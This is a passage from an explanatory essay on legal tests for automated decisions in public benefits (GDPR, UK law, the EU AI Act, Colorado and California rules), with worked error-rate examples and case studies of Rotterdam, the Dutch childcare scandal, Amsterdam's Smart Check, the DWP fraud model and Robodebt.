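It is also unclear what counts as "strongly", because the CJEU set no percentage. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the conclusion that the score was a decision rests on a factual finding about what banks did with low scores. This reasoning suggests looking at how often officials follow the tool's adverse results, rather than how often they agree with it overall.

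Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, 900 to pay a claim in full and 100 to reduce it. Officials in the first office accept all 900 favourable recommendations and 60 of the unfavourable ones. Officials in the second accept 862 favourable ones and 98 unfavourable ones. Both offices agree with the tool 96% of the time, but only the second resembles the bank in *SCHUFA*, because an unfavourable recommendation there nearly always leads to an unfavourable result. Accepting 98 of 100 unfavourable recommendations wouldn't prove that the officials had stopped thinking, since the tool might be right about those 98 claims. The CJEU did not ask whether the bank would have refused the same people without the score.

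It is also harder to argue that a flag is a decision with a significant effect, because a flag leads to a check rather than a refusal. The British fraud model typically adds a short delay to approved requests, which is hardly comparable to losing a loan. The argument would be much stronger if an agency stopped someone's rent money for three months while a flagged file waited for a reviewer.

Even a claimant who wins all these arguments may not get the software switched off, because a national law can authorise automated decisions. The GDPR's preamble specifically mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a right to contest the decision only where the agency relies on contract or consent. But the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights, and must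 also require sound statistical methods and measures against error and discrimination. Such a law also can't authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and data minimisation. *SCHUFA* may therefore do more to secure these safeguards in public bodies than to stop automated decisions.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The lawyer Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions.

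Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into British statute the position that EU regulators had reached by interpretation. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, so an official who relies on a risk score may have to show more independent work than one who relies on a plain calculation. Ministers can also make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful, so the test could change without a new act.

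Erskine-Fox describes a shift in the rules on decisions made by software alone, from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A public body that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law firm Wiggin notes that strict limits still apply to automated decisions that use sensitive data, so an agency could not simply automate the decision on Petrie's disability claim based on her medical records.

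The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is still working out what the new test means in practice. On 31 March 2026, it opened a consultation on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It plans to withdraw the older guidance once the new version is final. The legal blog Inside Privacy calls the draft the regulator's first detailed interpretation of the new provisions.

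Wiggin explains that the ICO proposes to read "decision" broadly, as a conclusion or outcome. That makes it easier to argue that an intermediate step, such as assigning a care level, is itself a decision. British courts may take account of EU rulings made after 2020, such as *SCHUFA*, but don't have to follow them.

According to a summary for employers published by Chambers, a legal directory, the person involved must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. Under that standard, a review that begins only when a claimant complains doesn't count as involvement in the original decision, although it may satisfy the duty to provide human intervention afterwards. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) refers to evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement".

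The British test also produces an odd result for approvals. Under Article 22A, a legal effect counts whether it is good or bad for the person. So when the Department for Work and Pensions automatically approves an unflagged request for an advance, it seems to be making a significant decision by software alone, while a flagged request that an official investigates falls outside the provisions. The claimants most at risk from the model therefore have fewer rights under these articles. They do get what the articles are meant to secure, a decision by an official, but only if that official makes a real assessment.

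### The AI Act's four exemptions

The AI Act regulates the tool. Once software meets the Act's definition of an AI system, the main question is whether it is high-risk. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits and deciding whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Article 6(3) releases a system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It gives four situations in which this applies:

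- The system performs a narrow procedural task. The Act's preamble mentions sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, for example by polishing the language of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An agency might use such a system to find officials whose refusals are unusually frequent.
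- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The preamble's examples include indexing and searching files, linking data sources and translating documents.

An official's signature is not on this list. Article 14 requires every high-risk system to allow human oversight, so if an official's presence were enough to make a system low-risk, any developer who complied with Article 14 would escape the high-risk rules, including Article 14 itself. An agency therefore can't defend a tool that recommends care levels simply by pointing out that someone approves each recommendation.

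The exemption for preparatory tasks is the most tempting one to claim for decision support, because almost anything done before sign-off prepares for it. There is a good case for exempting a tool that finds all the medical reports in Petrie's file and puts them in date order. The case is weaker for a tool that reads the reports and suggests level two, because it does a large part of the assessment itself.

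Article 6(3) also makes any system used for an Annex III purpose high-risk if it profiles people, even if one of the exemptions would otherwise apply. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes predictions about someone's health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Petrie's fraud score easily meets that definition. It is still arguable whether a tool that only selects files for a fraud check is being used to grant or revoke benefits. An agency could say that the official does that later, from the evidence. That reading would leave many welfare risk scores outside the high-risk rules, and it is hard to reconcile with the reasons for listing public benefits in Annex III.

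The word "preparatory" has very different effects in the GDPR and the AI Act. In *SCHUFA*, the judges held that calling a score preparatory did not take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act does exempt preparatory systems, unless they profile people. The two laws therefore treat a risk score that officials rely on in similar ways, but they treat a search tool rather differently.

Developers make the initial classification themselves and must document their reasons if they rely on an exemption. The Act required the Commission to provide guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on 19 May. The draft has a separate part on Annex III and gives examples of systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk. The Commission warns that the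 list isn't exhaustive and may change, so an agency can't assume a tool is exempt just because no example resembles it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for systems with Annex III uses to 2 December 2027, which leaves more time to settle these points. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### American tests of influence

Under the US federal memorandum described earlier, AI is high-impact if its output is *a* principal basis for a significant decision. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so an official who reads the file and also relies heavily on a score may still be using high-impact AI. However, the agency itself describes how much weight the score received, even when it wants to avoid the extra safeguards.

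Colorado has tried to write a more precise test. Its 2024 AI act, the first comprehensive one passed by a US state, covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that they assisted in making the decision and could alter its outcome. The act never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), industry objected to the act's burdens, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block it, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026.

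The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The bill covers essential government services and public benefits, among other areas. But its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", and a state benefits office doesn't obviously fit that description.

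The law covers any technology, AI or not, that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output that guides a decision about someone. But it excludes a good deal of decision support, including calculators, ordinary spreadsheets, tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, and activities relating to fraud prevention technology.

Regulators then had to define "de minimis". In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions. Under Standard 1, a factor would be de minimis only if it was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and a factor that was more than that would still count even if other evidence mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor would be de minimis if it was not substantial, and an output could fall out of scope if independent evidence played a significantly larger role. The department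 adopted Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation.

Standard 2 brings back the repealed act's phrase "substantial factor" by using it to define "de minimis", which is strange because "de minimis" ordinarily means negligible. If Petrie's official had given the suggested care level some weight but relied mainly on a medical examination, Standard 1 would probably cover the suggestion, but this definition might exclude it from Standard 2.

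Under both versions in the notice, an output is presumed to have influenced the decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen the evidence, and the outcome was consistent with it. Under Standard 2, an organisation could rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information consistent with the outcome, understood the subject and had authority to decide. These conditions are close to what European regulators require for human involvement to count. Genuine review can therefore take a decision outside the Colorado law, but the organisation has to prove it happened.

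Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the tool's conclusion independently. He argues that this penalises accurate tools and removes the incentive to review cases. He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But the organisation that made the decision has the records and the claimant doesn't, so it seems fair to ask the organisation to explain. The organisation also still has an incentive to review cases, because it can rebut the presumption by documenting independent review.

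Crenshaw also wants the department to confirm that the law doesn't cover fixed "if-then" cut-offs, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. That would reintroduce the distinction between AI and other tools into a law written largely without it. A hard cut-off can also settle an outcome more completely than any score.

The Colorado Attorney General must adopt the required rules before 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. Litigation may delay enforcement further. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that a federal court had barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act or its replacement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

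California's test differs from Colorado's and resembles the European one. California's new rules also start on 1 January 2027, but they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds and don't cover public benefits. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they cover only technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules cover tools that only "guide or assist" a decision, as long as they materially influence it. A hiring manager who thinks carefully about a score but is partly persuaded by it could therefore fall outside California's rules and inside Colorado's.

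### Three kinds of output under each test

The table applies the tests to a fraud flag that sends a case for review, a recommended benefit amount that officials normally accept, and a summary of a file. It assumes that a learned model produces each output and, for Colorado, that the law covers the agency and the final rules follow Standard 2. Most entries are judgements about how the tests would probably apply, since few of these situations have a ruling that directly addresses them.

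| Test | Flag for review | Recommended amount, normally accepted | Summary of a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with *SCHUFA* | Probably outside, unless the flag itself stops payment or nearly always leads to refusal | Inside if officials merely sign; arguably inside if they follow nearly every low figure | Usually outside; doubtful if the official reads nothing else |
| UK Article 22A | Outside if the official then makes a real assessment | Inside if involvement isn't meaningful; a high acceptance rate is evidence, not proof | Outside if the official can and does look beyond the summary |
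| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | High-risk if selecting cases counts as an Annex III use, because the score is profiling | High-risk, whoever signs | Possibly exempt as a preparatory task, unless the tool profiles the person |
| US federal "principal basis" | Presumed high-impact if the flag is a principal basis for detecting fraud | High-impact | Depends on how far the official relies on it |
| Colorado "materially influence" | Probably excluded as fraud prevention | Presumed covered; the agency can show independent review | Excluded if the tool only summarises |

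## How can a tool cause harm before an official opens the file?

Before an official opens the file, a tool can cause harm by determining whom the agency investigates, whose payments it delays and who has to supply proof. A fraud flag often falls outside the rules on automated decisions because an official still has to decide the case. But even an official who reads the file carefully can't undo the investigation, and may never see the people the tool passed over.

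An investigation can be hard on people even when human review reaches the right answer. Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61, receives welfare from the Dutch city of Rotterdam. According to Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), the city's risk model picked her for investigation in 2021. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The investigators took more than five months to close the case and found nothing wrong. Ceelie, whom the city had also investigated in 2015, said the experience had driven her to suicidal thoughts. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model, says some investigations involve home visits in which officials reportedly sift through laundry and count toothbrushes.

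### What happens to 100,000 claims

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its tool catches 70% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,300 | 93,700 | 100,000 |

Only 22% of the flags are right, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1.

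Suppose officials review all 6,300 flagged claims and clear 80% of the honest people among them. The agency then wrongly finds against the remaining 980 honest people. If the officials also confirm every real fraud, 41% of their adverse findings are wrong. Better officials could reduce the 980, in principle to zero, but all 4,900 honest people who were flagged would still have gone through an investigation.

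This would still be a useful tool. If the agency checked 6,300 claims at random, it would find about 126 frauds, so the tool finds 11 times as many. To find 1,400 frauds by random checks, the agency would have to investigate about 70,000 claims, nearly all of them honest. The harm from a false flag depends on what it leads to, which may be a phone call or a suspended benefit.

### When the tool is harder on one group

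Suppose the claimants belong to two groups, A and B, with the same rate of fraud. The tool catches 70% of the fraud in each group, but it also flags 4% of honest people in group A and 9% in group B. Officials clear 80% of the honest people they review in either group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 1,120 | 280 |
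| Honest people flagged | 3,136 | 1,764 |
| Honest people wrongly found against | 627 | 353 |
| Share of honest people wrongly found against | 0.8% | 1.8% |

The totals are still 4,900 false flags and 980 wrong findings. But an honest person in group B is 2.25 times as likely as one in group A to be investigated, and 2.25 times as likely to receive a wrong finding. Fair review reduces both groups' risk of a wrong finding by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. To equalise that risk, officials would have to clear about 91% of the honest people flagged in group B and 80% of those flagged in group A. Even then, honest people in group B would be investigated more often.

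The officials could not detect this disparity from an individual file, however carefully they read it, because it depends on how many honest people in each group the tool did not flag, and the officials don't review those people's files. A supervisor who added up the results might notice that 86% of the flagged claims from group B were honest, compared with 74% from group A, which would be a useful warning.

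The officials also record different fraud rates for the two groups, 2.2 per 100 claims in group A and 3.2 in group B, although the true rate in both is 2. If the agency uses those records to build its next tool, the new tool will treat membership of group B, or anything associated with it, as a sign of fraud.

### Rotterdam and the sources of error

Such disparities can come from the data about each person, the past cases used to build the model, the choice of inputs or the threshold. Rotterdam had problems with all four. From 2017 to 2021, the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients using a boosted-tree model with 500 trees and 315 inputs.

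Some of the data were poor. One input recorded the language a person spoke, using codes for 265 languages, and many people had the code 0. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that it did not understand what the 0 meant, yet people with that code were more likely than others to get a high score. Other inputs came from caseworkers' impressions. The Pulitzer Center gives the example of a note that a woman's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle" were unsuitable for a job application. Caseworkers were less likely to comment on the attitude of people with poor Dutch, and a missing comment slightly raised the score of a migrant profile that Lighthouse tested.

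A learned model also needs a target, the outcome it tries to predict. For fraud, agencies usually take the target from the results of past investigations. The model therefore learns to predict what investigators found, which may differ from what people did. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts how a British medical school built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, using its earlier admissions decisions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so.

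Rotterdam trained its model on 12,707 past investigations, and the "fraud" label covered unintentional breaches as well as deliberate ones. The city had chosen some of the people investigated at random and found others through anonymous tips or investigations of a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse explains how this can skew a model even if no caseworker is prejudiced. If tips uncover more breaches than the group investigations do, and lead the city to more women than men, the model will associate being a woman with fraud. The training data also didn't represent welfare recipients in general. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, although age affected the score more than any other input.

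Even when an agency leaves out a characteristic such as ethnicity, a tool can still use inputs associated with it, such as postcode. These inputs are called proxies. Rotterdam's model did not use ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 of its inputs concerned language. To measure their effect, Lighthouse made two copies of the training data, gave everyone poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other, and ran both through the model. People were about 2.2 times as likely to score above the threshold with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

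The model used sex directly, not through a proxy, because the city had included it as an input. In a similar test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. When Ceelie tried a reconstruction of the model, changing "male" to "female" raised her score from just over 0.40 to 0.51. The effects also added up, and the model flagged an imaginary migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

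These tests show what raised a score, but not how often the model was wrong about each group. Lighthouse did not have the investigators' findings for the people in the data, so it couldn't check whether women or people with poor Dutch had broken the rules more often.

Rotterdam's last choice was the threshold. The city ranked everyone by score and drew its referrals from the top tenth, on average about 1,000 people a year. A cut-off based on rank flags the same share of people whether fraud is common or rare. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that uncover a breach, then at a base rate of 21%, investigating 1,000 flagged people would uncover about 315 breaches, compared with 210 under random selection, and the other 685 people would have done nothing wrong.

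The director of the city's income department told reporters that human consultants always assessed the people with high scores and made the final decision about their benefits. Those assessments may well have prevented wrong penalties, but they didn't affect who was investigated. In 2021 Rotterdam's independent auditor, the Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), criticised the city for not evaluating whether its algorithms were better than the human systems they replaced. The city executive accepted all the auditor's recommendations, according to the auditor's report *gekleurde technologie*, and paused the model that year. By 2023 the city was selecting people for investigation at random.

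Older methods of choosing whom to investigate also harmed people. The model selected at most a third of the people Rotterdam investigated each year. A man whom the Pulitzer Center calls Oran came under investigation because staff had decided to look at single men. The city pursued him for €6,000, and he needed two court appeals and about three years to clear his name.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

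In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, who pay childcare benefits, introduced a risk classification model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and that people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and began an investigation, so the money stopped before anyone had established that something was wrong.

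A civil servant had to review each flagged application by hand but was not told why its score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The reviewer could look for a mistake in the application but couldn't judge whether there had been a good reason to suspect it. The authorities asked parents for more evidence but often would not tell them what was missing.

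The rules were so strict that a missing signature on a childcare contract, or one late payment of the parent's own contribution, could lead to a demand for a large sum, payable at once. Investigators who examine enough paperwork under such rules will find faults in any group, and they will find more in the group they examine most. The model adjusted itself based on experience, and Amnesty describes this as a discriminatory loop that flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. The authorities also had a financial motive, because they had to recover enough money to pay for the fraud operation.

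The country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began investigating after a tip in 2017. The tax authorities first told it that they did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, then admitted in 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete. In its 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the regulator concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and unnecessary because a less intrusive method was available. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. According to the decision imposing the fine, the model used nationality from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The benefits office stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for objections and complaints, and abandoned it in July 2020, according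 to a government letter published by Officiële bekendmakingen.

Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was not responsible for all of this. Amnesty calls it a small but important part of the affair, and Lighthouse says the extent of its role remains unclear. Officials also used nationality, independently of the model's scores, when they looked for organised fraud. The repayment rules could have ruined any family that faced them, and the model made some families more likely than others to do so.

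### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about this history and tried to do better. Normally, a caseworker there reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. From 2019, the city developed a learned model called Smart Check to take over that first screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, tested for bias and changed the design after objections from a council that included welfare recipients. The council still opposed the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

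The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model that shows how each input affects the score, and used only 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. They left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. The system would flag any application that scored above 0.56. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would then check whether the application really needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would make the decision.

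In 2022 the city ran the model on earlier applications. Experts then investigated the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these error rates for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who got a flag | 25.86% | 43.88% |
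| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures. On the fourth, it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often wrong. Both findings can be true because the two groups differed in the share of applications worth investigating, which the figures imply was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others.

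The relation between the measures is exact. Let p be the share of a group's applications that are worth investigating, t the share of those that the model catches, and w the share of its flags that are wrong. The false positive rate, the third measure in the table, is then

t × p/(1 − p) × w/(1 − w).

If p differs between two groups, a model with the same t and w for both must have different false positive rates. No adjustment can equalise all three unless the model makes no mistakes or is useless. So the city had to choose which measure to equalise. It chose the second, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The mathematics also takes p as given, but p depends on what investigators regard as worth investigating, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

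The first version of the tool was, by the city's chosen measure, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

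To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted. Among the applications that had been worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse for the rest. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The register entry described the model as fairer and better at spotting which applications needed checking.

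In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse thinks the threshold for flagging was probably too low, because more than half of the training examples were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse found the reversal in bias harder to explain, though with so few applications, some of it could have been chance.

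The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. It went back to the caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, told reporters that going back was also a decision, and he has a point. The pilot is good evidence against that version of Smart Check, but it doesn't show that the old process is fair. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because people can only establish it after it has happened. She suggests it might be better to concentrate on preventing fraud.

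### The Universal Credit advances model

Britain's DWP still uses its fraud model for Universal Credit advances. The department trained it on the outcomes of past advances, so, like the Dutch cities' tools, it relies on earlier officials' decisions. The Dutch childcare officials knew that an application had scored high but not why, whereas the DWP's reviewers don't know that the model picked the case. This should make them less likely to presume guilt, but it doesn't change who gets referred.

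The DWP compared groups using data from April 2024 to March 2025. It divided each group's rate by a comparison group's rate, so a result of 1 means no difference. It counted a referral as correct if the official refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
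| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and officials refused about the same proportion of the referred requests in both groups. A reviewer would notice nothing odd, because a referral of a foreign claimant was about as likely to be right as any other. But if those referrals were right no more often, the model must also have produced at least 2.27 times as many false alarms per request for non-UK nationals, and these fall on honest claimants. For people aged 55 to 65, false alarms were at least 2.8 times as frequent. The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, so the figure means little.

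The DWP accepts that the results for nationality and some age groups need attention and says it will retrain the model. It regards the results for couples and people with an illness as good because both figures are below 1, but that is a weak test. Multiplying the two figures shows that couples' requests led to about a fifth as many confirmed frauds as single people's, but 83% as many referrals. A better-targeted model would have referred far fewer couples.

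The department gives several reasons for its overall conclusion that there are "minimal concerns" about discrimination. It points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a group may attract flags because impostors imitate it. This is plausible, but honest people in that group can still be wrongly flagged. The department's strongest argument is that flagged claimants who turn out to be eligible face a median delay of one day, which makes the harm from a typical false flag far smaller than in the Netherlands. However, the median doesn't show how long the longest waits are, and people ask for advances because they can't cover their costs until the first payment.

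The DWP's main defence is that a human always makes the final decision on a referral. This addresses complaints about wrongful refusals if the review is real, but not complaints about unequal checks, because the human review is itself the check people are complaining about.

The published analysis from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could measure only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the department's equality questions about the others. An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it examined, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that a parliamentary committee concluded the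 department had not looked closely enough at the effects of its machine learning.

The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed its inquiry in August 2026 without further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says confidential information from the DWP satisfied it that "nationality, or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens with protected rights face no increased risk of disadvantage. The DWP's figures group all foreign nationals together, so they neither confirm nor contradict that conclusion. But they show that leaving nationality out of a model doesn't ensure equal treatment by nationality, as Amsterdam also found.

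The approach may spread to other parts of Universal Credit. The DWP has piloted similar models for claims involving people who live together, self-employment, savings and housing, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says internal documents show disparities in pilot models too.

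### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm on a larger scale without a learned model or a risk score. Officials had long compared welfare recipients' tax records with the fortnightly income those recipients reported, and treated a large discrepancy as a reason to look further. A compliance officer would read the file, ask the recipient about the difference and, if necessary, get pay details from the employer. The department did this for about 20,000 files a year. Under Robodebt, it stopped these checks and treated the tax figure as enough to establish a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

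The robodebt scheme used income averaging. It divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight, and automatically raised a debt where the estimate differed from what the person had reported, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

In an invented example, a casual worker earns A$1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then has no work for the next 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, truthfully reports no earnings, and receives A$550 a fortnight. Under the example's simplified rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

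Her tax record shows A$15,600 for the year, which averages A$600 a fortnight. Someone who earned that much each fortnight would receive A$250 less in benefits each time. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$250 for each of the 13 fortnights, a debt of A$3,250, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she received no benefits then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

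The tax office had the right total for the year, and the worker had reported the right amount for each fortnight. The mistake was to treat the yearly total as evidence of earnings in particular fortnights. Averaging works for someone who earns the same all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to do so. Averaging is particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

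That inquiry, a royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, it found that officials had previously used averaging only "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information. It also found that the scheme's use of averaging was inconsistent with social security law. The government had planned to apply the scheme to more than 850,000 cases, and about 526,000 people received debt notices. Some took out loans or drew on their retirement savings to pay. The scheme covered overpayments going back to 2010–11, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, so people might have to find payslips from years earlier to prove they owed nothing.

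The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government persisted with it until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the summary of the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. LSJ puts the reimbursement at more than A$720 million, for about 430,000 debts.

Robodebt gives some idea of how much the reviewers in the earlier example matter. Without them, all 4,900 honest people who were flagged would start with a finding against them, instead of 980. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". An officer would have seen at once that the casual worker owed nothing if they had asked for her payslips, but would have sent her the same bill if they had merely signed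 off the averaged figure.

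## What do officials do with a tool's advice?

Officials sometimes follow a tool's advice when it is wrong, sometimes notice the mistake and correct it, and sometimes reject advice that is right. Joan Petrie's official traced the red mark to an outdated tax record and corrected the mistake, then within a few minutes accepted the suggested care level without checking it.

### Deference, distrust and stereotypes

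Automation bias means following a tool's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or without looking for such evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, such as penalising an honest claimant because the tool flagged a discrepancy that the file explains. It can also lead to errors of omission, where an official misses a problem because the tool raised no alert.

To test for automation bias, researchers need cases where the tool's advice is wrong and the official has, or could easily get, information that contradicts it, because agreement with a tool doesn't prove bias. In a stricter test, they also present the same wrong advice as coming from a person. If officials follow the advice equally often whichever source it is attributed to, they may trust advice too much, but they don't trust machines more than people.

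The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of algorithms. People may stop relying on a tool after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Frequent overrides don't prove aversion, because the overrides may be correct. They are evidence of it when people do worse than they would have by following the advice.

Selective adherence means following a tool's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person being assessed. The clearest way to test for it is to give officials the same advice on files that differ only in a detail such as the surname. Field data can only approximate this test, because real people with the same score usually differ in other ways.

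Research on automation bias and research on aversion, the opposite problem, come from rather different traditions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that many studies of automation bias concern cockpits and medical diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a person could find. Studies of aversion mostly involve forecasts of what people will do, where even a good tool is often wrong. Government tools are used both for facts that someone can check, such as whether Petrie still has a second employer, and for forecasts, such as whether a child will come to harm.

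### Three teachers and a score

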